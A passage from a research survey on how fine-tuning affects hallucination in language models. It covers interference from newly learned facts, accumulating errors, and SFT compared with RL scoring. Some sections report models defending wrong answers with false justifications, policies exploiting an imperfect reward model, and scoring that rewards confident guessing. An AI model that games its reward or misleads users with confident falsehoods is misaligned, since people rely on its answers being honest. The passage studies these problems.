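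Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best results, better than training on HighlyKnown ones. One likely reason is that a HighlyKnown answer already has almost no loss, so the example can teach the model little beyond the form of the reply. With a MaybeKnown example, the right answer competes with wrong ones, and training strengthens an association already formed in pretraining. The model may then learn to favour its better-supported answers on other questions too. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but they found that the gain came mainly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was about 10 points higher than after training on HighlyKnown examples.

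All the training sets used the same short question-and-answer format, so format cannot explain why their results differed. This is evidence against the strictest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the models learned Unknown facts slowly, which supports the hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions at its best stopping point and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and 61.8% of its answers were right both times. It therefore answered 36% and then 34% of all test questions correctly, compared with 43% and 39% for the model trained on the original answers. Wrong answers fell much more, from 57% to 22% at the best stopping point and from 61% to 21% after 50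 epochs.

### Three explanations for the lost facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. It stayed near 96% when they left the Unknown facts out of the training data.

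They considered three explanations, each of which makes a different prediction.

- Cloned behaviour: the model learns to guess, as the knowledge-mismatch argument holds. The harm should then be similar whatever the new facts are about.
- Limited capacity: new facts displace old ones because the model has limited room. The harm should then depend on how many new facts it learns.
- Interference: learning a fact about one thing disturbs stored facts about similar things. The harm should then depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

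To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts of both kinds, and the question wording was the same. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

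They also tested intermediate cases by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. The table shows the results with 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities, where 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
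|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues measured the similarities before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot have produced the pattern. The answers affected the loss much less than the names did. With a million new facts, replacing the real countries with invented or random labels left the loss between 38 and 41 points for name-like places and at 4 points for identifiers.

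This is strong evidence against a simple capacity limit, since a million facts about random identifiers should also use up capacity. It fits the interference explanation well. Ghosh and colleagues found that fully tuned models reused phrases from training examples on similar subjects, which may be a related effect.

### How Bergadena could change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key k_x, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and each possible answer y has a direction u_y. A matrix W links the two, and the score of answer y for subject x is

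s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose it now trains on a new fact with subject j and answer a. One training step changes the matrix by

ΔW = η(u_a − ū)k_jᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The same change alters the score of answer y for an old subject h by

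η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which measures how far two lists of numbers point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the new subject's key and the old one's. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the two keys overlap. If it rises above the score of "Italy", the model has forgotten where Milan is. Learning a fact about an identifier whose key has almost no overlap with Milan's barely changes Milan's scores.

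With invented numbers, suppose that "Italy" leads "Greece" by 2 for Milan, and that each new fact about a place in Greece raises the score of "Greece" by 0.1 times the overlap. At an overlap of 0.7, 29 such facts would erase the lead, while at 0.05 it would take about 400. In practice the new places are spread over many countries and their effects partly cancel. The theory treats what remains as random noise, whose size grows with the square root of

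S = number of new facts × average squared overlap

The risk of forgetting also falls as the old answer's lead grows. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues also found that ordinary SFT on the 16,000 real facts lowered accuracy more on MaybeKnown questions (from about 64% to 43%) than on HighlyKnown ones.

The theory is hard to reconcile with the measured similarities, however. A million identifiers with an overlap of 0.45 would give an S of at least 200,000. S cannot exceed 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places, because the overlap is at most 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they reduced performance by at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. To produce the observed order, the identifiers' overlap would have to be below about 0.07. The true overlap could possibly be that low, since representations in language models often share a large common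 component that makes even unrelated ones look similar. Kaplan and colleagues claim to predict only which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much, but even that prediction depends on a better measure of overlap.

Changes inside the model provide more direct support. In every condition, the representations of real places shifted by about 5% while the model learned the question format, measured as one minus the cosine similarity to their original position. The shift then grew to about 11% with name-like places but stayed near 5% with identifiers.

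### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the loss, a developer could try to hold the model's existing predictions in place while it learns. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and new facts together with the loss

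L = L_SFT + λ KL(saved copy ‖ model)

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the model for moving its token probabilities away from those of the saved copy. Self-distillation reduced the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new ones. The table compares it with other methods on the same 16,000 facts.

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
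|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary SFT on known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |

The penalty seems to work by protecting competing answers. When Kaplan and colleagues applied it only to the saved copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, it worked about as well as the full version. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no benefit. Penalising changes to the weights did not help much either.

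LoRA learned about 95% of the new facts but scored about 10 points lower on the old ones. This qualifies Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that LoRA does not change a model's knowledge, although they trained their models on general requests rather than thousands of isolated facts.

Training only the attention layers could help a developer who wants to teach a manner of answering and nothing else. These layers move information between the tokens of a text, while the feed-forward layers between them process each token separately and seem to store many of the facts. With the feed-forward layers frozen, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, which left little new knowledge to interfere with the old. This may not carry over to larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report in an appendix that in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training the full attention layers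 did not prevent forgetting, and that preventing it required limiting training to a single component of those layers.

### The same test on ordinary instructions

Lists of isolated facts are unlike most SFT datasets, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. For 200 requests, a larger language model compared Qwen's answers with reference answers. The researchers separately tested Qwen on 229 factual questions in the HighlyKnown category.

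| Model | Preferred over the reference answer | Factual accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 0.820 |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 0.795 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 0.852 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 0.860 |

After ordinary SFT, the judge preferred the model's answers much more often than before, but the answers were slightly less factually accurate. A developer who looked only at the preference rate would have concluded that the training had clearly worked.

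The fall from 0.820 to 0.795 amounts to about six questions, which could be noise. The changes during training are more informative. Accuracy rose to 0.869 after three epochs, then fell to 0.803 after the fourth and 0.795 after the fifth. The model apparently first became better at using what it knew and then lost some of that ability, as in the controlled experiments. Stopping after three epochs would have given better accuracy than the base model had, and better than either remedy achieved at the end. But style, judged by the preference rate, was best after the fourth epoch, so Kaplan and colleagues used that epoch for the preference comparison, although accuracy had already fallen by then.

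### Whether learned guessing is ruled out

Kaplan and colleagues argue that their results are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation, because training on random identifiers exposed the model to just as many unknown facts without doing much harm. Their argument applies more to forgetting than to guessing, since both studies define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before fine-tuning. The knowledge-mismatch argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer, and a model could become more willing to invent answers to those without forgetting anything.

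Neither study measures that willingness directly. Kaplan and colleagues tested forgetting on facts the model knew. Gekhman and colleagues included Unknown questions in their test, but their ordinary fine-tuned model answered every question, so its abstention rate was already zero and could not fall. Kang and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar questions come closer to measuring it. Random identifiers may also be too easy to distinguish from real names. A model could learn to give arbitrary answers about strings beginning with "Loc_" without changing how it treats ordinary places.

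Some of Gekhman and colleagues' findings fit both explanations. When the model learned unknown facts, its accuracy fell by up to 14 points on the kinds of fact it had trained on, and by up to 6 points on the seven kinds absent from training. They took the smaller drop as a sign that the model was learning to give ungrounded answers, since learning where a place is should not affect answers about who founded a company. But interference could also spread between kinds of fact if the names are similar enough. The result with "I don't know" labels fits both explanations too, because the labels removed both the practice in guessing and the new facts that could interfere with old ones.

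A more direct test would train a model on facts about random identifiers, then ask about real places it never knew, allowing it to decline to answer. If it guessed more often than before training, it would have learned to guess while forgetting little. Until someone runs such a test, it is most reasonable to think that interference explains much of the damage to existing knowledge and that learned guessing may add further errors.

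### Ending with familiar facts

A model can also fail to produce a fact that it still stores, so some of these failures may not be forgetting. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught the model the facts about 2,000 of them in extra pretraining, then used half of these people for fine-tuning and half for testing. The other 1,000 supplied facts that the model did not know.

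In one experiment, they made every fact of one kind in the fine-tuning data unknown to the model and kept the other three kinds known. Accuracy on the unknown kind fell by more than half on average, for example from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. Accuracy on the other kinds fell much less. A small number of unknown birth years did far more harm when they were the only birth years in the data than when they appeared alongside known ones. The risk therefore depends on more than the overall share of new facts in a dataset. The researchers found the same patterns with real facts from EntityQuestions.

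Wording seems to determine how far the effect spreads. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested it on variants about people it knew. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. This is a reason to be cautious about what Kaplan and colleagues call semantic overlap, because their invented names look like place names and also share pieces of text with real ones.

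Dang and colleagues trace the failures to attention. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it began its answer, and its accuracy fell. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the errors. But on a test of real Wikidata facts, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the names fell further, so weaker attention to names cannot be the whole explanation.

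One remedy, KnownPatch, reorders the training data so that the model trains on unknown facts first and on a small set of known facts at the end. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on the Wikidata questions was slightly higher. Shuffling the same examples together worked much less well. Even 5% helped, and the benefit extended to kinds of fact that the final set did not cover.

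A few familiar examples could hardly have retaught the model so many other facts, so much of the knowledge must still have been in its weights, and the final examples made it usable. However, these runs lasted only three epochs, whereas Dang and colleagues used 20 when they wanted the model to learn most of the new facts. KnownPatch may therefore repair the early disturbance more easily than the forgetting that Gekhman and colleagues saw after 50 epochs. The tests also cover people the model already knew about, so they do not measure how many newly taught facts the model retains after the final stage.

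## Errors that accumulate over a long answer

The experiments on new facts tested answers a few words long, but chatbot answers often run to hundreds of tokens. A mistake near the start becomes part of the text that the model continues. SFT gives the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, because during training it predicts each token after the demonstrator's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. In use, the model continues from tokens it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

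Suppose a model wrongly writes that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1908. Annotators who know the date never write that sentence, so no demonstration shows how to continue it. The model might correct itself, or it might go on to describe the discovery that won her the 1908 prize. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) report in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that this mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text it continues makes errors accumulate, and that perplexity fails to capture the effect. Researchers normally compute perplexity on text written by people, so it doesn't measure how the model continues after its own mistakes.

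### The worst case

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on this problem for behaviour cloning in general, and the bound grows with the square of the task's length. Here is the argument for a model that writes T tokens and loses one point for each wrong one.

1. Along the demonstrator's own text, the model picks a wrong token at an average rate of e per position. Over T positions, its chance of making any mistake is at most e × T.
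2. Until its first mistake, the model's text matches the demonstrator's, so the rate e applies.
3. After the first mistake, the model is continuing text that no demonstrator wrote, and e no longer applies. At worst, every remaining token is wrong, which costs up to T points.
4. The expected cost is therefore at most eT × T, or eT².

With an average error rate of e = 0.001 per token and an answer of T = 200 tokens, the chance of leaving the demonstrator's path is at most 0.2, and the expected number of wrong tokens is at most 0.2 × 200 = 40. It can reach 40 only if all the risk falls on the first token. If the risk is the same at every position, the worst case is about 19. A model that recovered immediately after each mistake would get only eT = 0.2 tokens wrong on average.

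Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the conditions for the smaller figure. If a mistake loses at most u points when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the learner loses at most u × e × T points in total, but e must now be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The mistake has to be repairable and the learner has to know how to repair it, and a low SFT loss doesn't guarantee either condition.

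Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. If it were applied to a chat model, an annotator would read the false sentence about 1908 in the model's draft and write a correction as the next sentence. This is more work than collecting finished answers, because each new version of the model makes different mistakes. RL also trains a model on text it has produced, but with scores instead of corrections.

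### The argument from (1 − e)^n

A simpler argument became popular in 2023 through Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has probability e of making an answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is about 0.13 for e = 0.01 and n = 200. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that an early mistake does not change the chance of a later one, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes LeCun's slide, which mentions the independence assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but argues that it is an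 open question whether real systems, especially those that check their outputs, satisfy the two assumptions.

The formula doesn't depend on the mismatch between training and use. It would also apply to a human writer who made an irreparable mistake in 1% of tokens. It gives the chance of a flawless answer, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound concerns the number of mistakes. In the example, the model makes two mistakes per 200 tokens on average, the same rate as in a short answer. The formula explains why long answers are rarely perfect, but not why a claim would be less reliable in a long answer than on its own.

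Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens carry very little risk. They separate k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Concentrating the risk on a few tokens does not by itself make a correct answer more likely. Suppose that 18 of the 200 tokens are key, in line with the 9% that Arbuzov and colleagues take from an earlier study, and that all the risk of the two expected mistakes falls on them. The chance of a correct answer is then (1 − 2/18)^18, or 0.12, slightly lower than before. Arbuzov and colleagues predict a slower decay because they also assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer's length. They have not fitted this assumption to data. It may hold for an argument that depends on a few decisions, but a biography can make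 new factual claims in every sentence.

### When behaviour cloning avoids the growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the worst case is avoidable under certain conditions. They analyse behaviour cloning with the log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. Because this loss adds up over the whole answer, a model that fits well has only a small chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in it. If the demonstrator always answers a prompt in the same way, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

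shortfall in score ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / N

Here R is the range of the total score for an answer, N is the number of demonstrations, and M is the number of candidate models that training chooses from. The formula does not include the length of the answer.

This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. A model with a 0.2 chance of departing from the demonstrator can lose an average of 40 points if each of 200 tokens is worth one point, but at most 0.2 if the whole answer is worth one point. Under the theorem, the chance of departing also need not rise with length. The earlier bound took the error rate per token as given, but longer demonstrations can provide more evidence for ruling out wrong models.

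The result rests on three main conditions, which language models meet to different degrees.

| Condition | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| The model uses shared weights for every step, so longer answers do not require it to learn a separate rule for each position | Yes, though longer answers can still be a harder task |
| The total score has a fixed range, whatever the length | Yes if a grader marks the whole answer right or wrong; no if every false claim costs a point |
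| One of the candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly | Doubtful, especially when the demonstrator looks facts up |

When the third condition fails, the loss in performance can again grow with length, even if the best candidate has a low average error per step. Foster and colleagues keep their bound independent of length only by using a stricter measure of misfit, which compares whole answers. Human demonstrators also vary in how they answer, which makes the guarantee improve more slowly as demonstrations are added. Its main term shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

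In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues varied the length from 50 to 500 steps and found no significant rise in the shortfall. They also trained a small GPT-2 to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order. This time the shortfall rose with length, although the model had the same architecture as its demonstrator. They attribute the rise to the task itself, because longer strings seem to require a more complex network. As evidence, they report that a rough measure of the network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose.

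For language models in general, they expect any growth in errors to come from difficulty in learning to match the demonstrator, and not to be an unavoidable result of predicting one token at a time. That answers the claim that such models are doomed, but errors can still accumulate when a model learns imperfectly from a finite dataset.

### Defending a false start

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for false statements that a model makes only because it made an earlier one. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" over 95% of the time, before showing any reasoning. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly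 and ChatGPT 39.9%, and both gave a justification for every wrong answer.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) When asked about each justification in a new conversation, without the original answer, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false justifications as wrong, including the claim that 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own. In most cases, therefore, the model could have avoided the false justification, but gave it because it fit the wrong answer already given.

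These percentages may be somewhat too high. In the sample checks the paper prints, the right reply is always "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised them. But that tendency cannot explain all the results. GPT-4 had credited one senator with attending the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked about him, it correctly replied that he had gone to Bowdoin.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on the senator questions. It cut the error rate to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained false claims that followed from an earlier mistake. Sampling at a higher temperature made little difference.

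Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models answer first and explain afterwards because people usually do so in conversation. If they are right, putting the answer before the explanation in example answers can lead a model to make false statements. The study cannot show how much SFT contributes, since both models had also been through RLHF and the researchers did not test the base models. Zhang and colleagues propose fine-tuning on examples that give a wrong solution, admit the mistake and then give the right one. This would let the model practise recovering from mistakes, as DAgger does to a greater extent, though the mistakes would not necessarily be ones the model makes itself.

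### Mistakes in the model's own history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Their task required no outside knowledge. The prompt paired words with numbers, and at each turn the model received one word and added its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models did not write out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

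The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, making a chosen share of them wrong. The more mistakes this history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate after a long history of correct replies, but mistakes in the history still lowered their accuracy. On this task, earlier errors therefore make later ones more likely, so long runs of mistakes are more likely than if errors were independent.

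Qwen3 models that reason before replying did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the earlier pattern. Another possible reason is that the history left out their earlier reasoning. The researchers found that the new reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals, so the models seem to have worked out each answer afresh. The result is therefore better evidence that the models resist old mistakes than that they can find and correct them within one chain of reasoning. Demonstrations of long reasoning may help with correction, since they include the false starts and repairs that a polished answer leaves out.

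Reasoning models could also carry out many more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with an accuracy of at least 80%. If errors were independent and never corrected, that would require an error rate of at most about one in 10,000 steps. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a correct total would be well under one in a billion. Long outputs can therefore be reliable on simple, well-specified work, but adding numbers from a supplied list doesn't test whether a model remembers facts correctly.

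### Why short answers matter for this explanation

Errors accumulate only after an earlier mistake, so accumulation cannot explain a wrong answer that consists of one name or date. Fine-tuned models also make such mistakes, as in Gudibande and colleagues' trivia tests and Gekhman and colleagues' experiments on new facts. Missing knowledge, forgetting and learned guessing can all cause them.

Accumulating errors may widen the gap between style and truthfulness in longer answers. A model that makes a false claim may have to make more false claims to support it, whereas a lapse in style rarely forces another. If the model omits a bullet point, it can use one on the next line, and once it has adopted an assured tone, it is likely to continue in that tone.

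The size of the effect depends on how much one false claim raises the risk of others. An answer with 20 claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, contains two false claims on average. If the first false claim raised the risk for every later one to 30%, the average would be 4.2. The chance of an answer with no false claims would be 12% in both cases, so a count of flawless answers would not show the difference. The biography scores that Lin, Gao and colleagues reported for FLAME count individual claims, but do not distinguish between errors that followed from an earlier mistake and independent errors.

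## Demonstrations compared with feedback on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it can directly lower the probability of false ones. SFT trains on demonstrations, each of which gives one acceptable answer to a prompt. The loss raises that answer's probability at the expense of all others, without distinguishing a confident falsehood from "I don't know". Feedback scores each answer the model gives, and can give an abstention a higher score than a falsehood.

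The form of training determines whose answers the model learns from, and the score determines which of those answers count as good. A developer can change either without changing the other, though people who argue for RL often conflate them.

### Eight attempts at one question

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method for reasoning models, makes this easy to calculate. The model answers the same prompt several times and each answer gets a score r. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, give the formula for each answer's advantage, which compares its score with those of the rest of the group:

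advantage = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to name the year a little-known bridge opened. It gives the right year once, gives a wrong year five times, and abstains twice.

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage if right = +1, abstain = 0, wrong = −1 | Advantage if right = 1, all else = 0 |
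|---|---|---|---|
| Right year | 1 | +2.12 | +2.65 |
| Wrong year | 5 | −0.71 each | −0.38 each |
| "I don't know" | 2 | +0.71 each | −0.38 each |

With the penalty for wrong answers, the two abstentions gain a total of 1.41 and the six answers that name a year lose the same amount. With right-or-wrong scoring, the abstentions lose 0.76 and the answers that name a year gain it. The prompt, the answers and the algorithm are the same in both columns, but the first scoring rule trains the model to abstain more and the second trains it to guess more. RL lets the developer penalize falsehood, but the developer has to include that penalty in the scoring.

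RL has an inherent advantage over demonstrations for teaching abstention. With demonstrations, as in R-Tuning, a developer must first find out which questions the model fails and then write labels to match. In RL, the rewards provide this information during training, because answering a question the model usually gets right earns more on average than abstaining. The information also stays up to date as the model changes.

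### InstructGPT before and after reinforcement learning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three stages. It reports results for both the finished model and a model trained only on demonstrations.

1. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations. With prompts from customers added, this gave about 13,000 training prompts for SFT on GPT-3.
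2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers. A reward model learned to predict the rankings by minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are its scores for the preferred and the rejected answer.
3. The model then answered 31,000 prompts and trained on the reward model's scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

   reward = r(x, y) − β log( p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) )

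OpenAI also continued to train the version it calls InstructGPT on pretraining text during the third stage, to limit declines in performance on other tasks. Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the SFT model 73.4% of the time.

The results on TruthfulQA depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the table, the figure before the slash is the percentage of answers that were truthful, and the figure after it is the percentage that were both truthful and informative. All figures are for the largest models. Models trained to grade answers scored them.

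| Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF, no pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions and answers | 28.4 / 25.1 | 51.5 / 27.1 | 75.5 / 75.2 | 71.2 / 68.9 |
| Instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain | 57.0 / 22.6 | 66.5 / 25.7 | 87.9 / 38.2 | 81.5 / 49.4 |
| Both | 43.8 / 24.2 | 85.2 / 20.6 | 94.4 / 58.8 | 61.0 / 31.5 |

With example questions alone, SFT raised truthfulness by 23 points, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only 2 points. Nearly all the gain came from true but uninformative answers. RLHF raised that share to about 69%, the strongest evidence in the paper that feedback can improve truthfulness in a way the demonstrations did not. The evidence is less clear-cut in the last row, where the SFT model gave more truthful answers than InstructGPT, though fewer useful ones. At 1.3 billion parameters, with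 the example questions, the two models hardly differed in their share of truthful and informative answers (26.7% and 28.5%).

OpenAI also measured closed-domain hallucination, meaning information in an answer that does not appear in the text the user supplied, for example in a summary. The company announced the models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), and the table of results that OpenAI published there gives these rates:

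| Model | Answers with invented information |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| SFT | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% |

The paper reports a rate of 21% for InstructGPT. By either figure, the model trained with RLHF made things up more than twice as often as the one trained only on demonstrations. This is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that SFT teaches models to hallucinate and RL corrects the problem.

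One possible reason is that the SFT model wrote shorter replies, since a short summary has little room for invented details. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model was writing very short or degenerate replies in a separate test on toxic text, but they did not check whether this affected the hallucination rates. Those rates also pool models of different sizes, and the tasks they cover (summarising, answering from a given text and extracting information) made up under 9% of the prompts in the reward model's data.

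These results do not refute the knowledge-mismatch argument, which covers only questions that a model answers from memory. TruthfulQA does test memory, but mostly with questions about popular misconceptions, so it does not measure guessing about obscure facts either.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the gaps between the SFT model and InstructGPT reflect the amount and kind of human data as well as the training method. The SFT model in these tables went through the demonstrations 16 times, while RL started from a different SFT model that went through them twice with 10% pretraining text mixed in. InstructGPT also benefited from all the rankings.

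### What the raters' votes reward

The reward model's loss depends on which answer raters preferred and, like the SFT loss, has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over "I don't know" 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and RL then makes such answers more common. If raters cannot tell that 1908 is wrong and 1911 is right, both years get the same score and RL does not favour the correct one. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers found fewer errors in assertive answers even though those answers contained more, so a reward model trained on their judgements would have learned to favour assertiveness.

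OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness therefore came from training on a score aimed mainly at helpfulness. A score aimed at truth might have produced larger gains.

Ouyang and colleagues also told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this taught the model to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. This was still better than GPT-3's reply, which said that pumpkins are strong magnets. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer, then described what "some experts" believe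 about the benefits. That reply sounds cautious but invents expert opinion. RLHF can teach a style without its substance, much as SFT can, if raters reward the style.

Raters also disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller. A reward model trained on such labels is at best a rough measure of quality. Lambert says that when a model is trained against a rough measure, real quality usually rises at first and then falls as the model finds answers that score well without being good. The penalty for moving away from the SFT model is meant to prevent this. In OpenAI's tests, answers got poor quality ratings with the penalty switched off (β = 0) and also with β = 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

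RL also hurt reading comprehension. On SQuAD v2, where the prompt tells the model to answer "Not in background" if the passage lacks the information, GPT-3 scored 64.3 without worked examples and the SFT model scored 57.7. RLHF without pretraining text lowered the score to 43.7, and mixing that text in raised it to 59.9. So RLHF made a model much better on TruthfulQA but worse at answering from a passage, which is also part of telling the truth.

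Lin, Gao and colleagues, who developed FLAME, later observed that the standard sequence of SFT followed by RL often leads a model to state more false facts. They traced causes to both steps.

### Scores that leave room for "I don't know"

A developer can avoid the raters' blind spots by having a program compare each answer with a known correct one. But this method has the problem shown in the last column of the eight-attempt table. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, and that models keep hallucinating partly because developers train and select them to do well on tests graded this way.

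Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points. Stating the threshold matters because a question about drug doses calls for more caution than a pub quiz.

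Kang and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale by using reinforcement learning to train a model on trivia. The model received 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering raised its expected score only when its chance of being right was above 60%. Changing only the score for abstaining made the model guess on unfamiliar questions instead of declining them.

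Their demonstrations also taught a model when to decline. It is hard to say which method does this better, because the demonstrations set the cut-off at about 50% and the RL score set it at 60%. A fair comparison would use the same base model, training questions and cut-off for both methods, then count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on new questions.

RL with a penalty for wrong answers also depends on the model having some ability to predict which of its answers are right. Suppose a model is right half the time but cannot predict when. Under Kang and colleagues' scores, each answer gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 on average, so the model's best policy is to abstain on everything. The same penalty would make a model whose internal probabilities are good predictors more truthful, and the model would still be useful. A developer who sets a large penalty should therefore check how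 many correct answers the model stops giving.

### Whether SFT memorises and RL generalises

Another argument for RL is that it transfers better to new tasks. Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic tasks with both methods and concluded that SFT memorises while RL generalises. Lin, Sang and colleagues summarise the work as showing that SFT models did well on the kind of task they were trained on but often failed when the instructions or observations changed. RL, which started from an SFT model, worked better under those changes.

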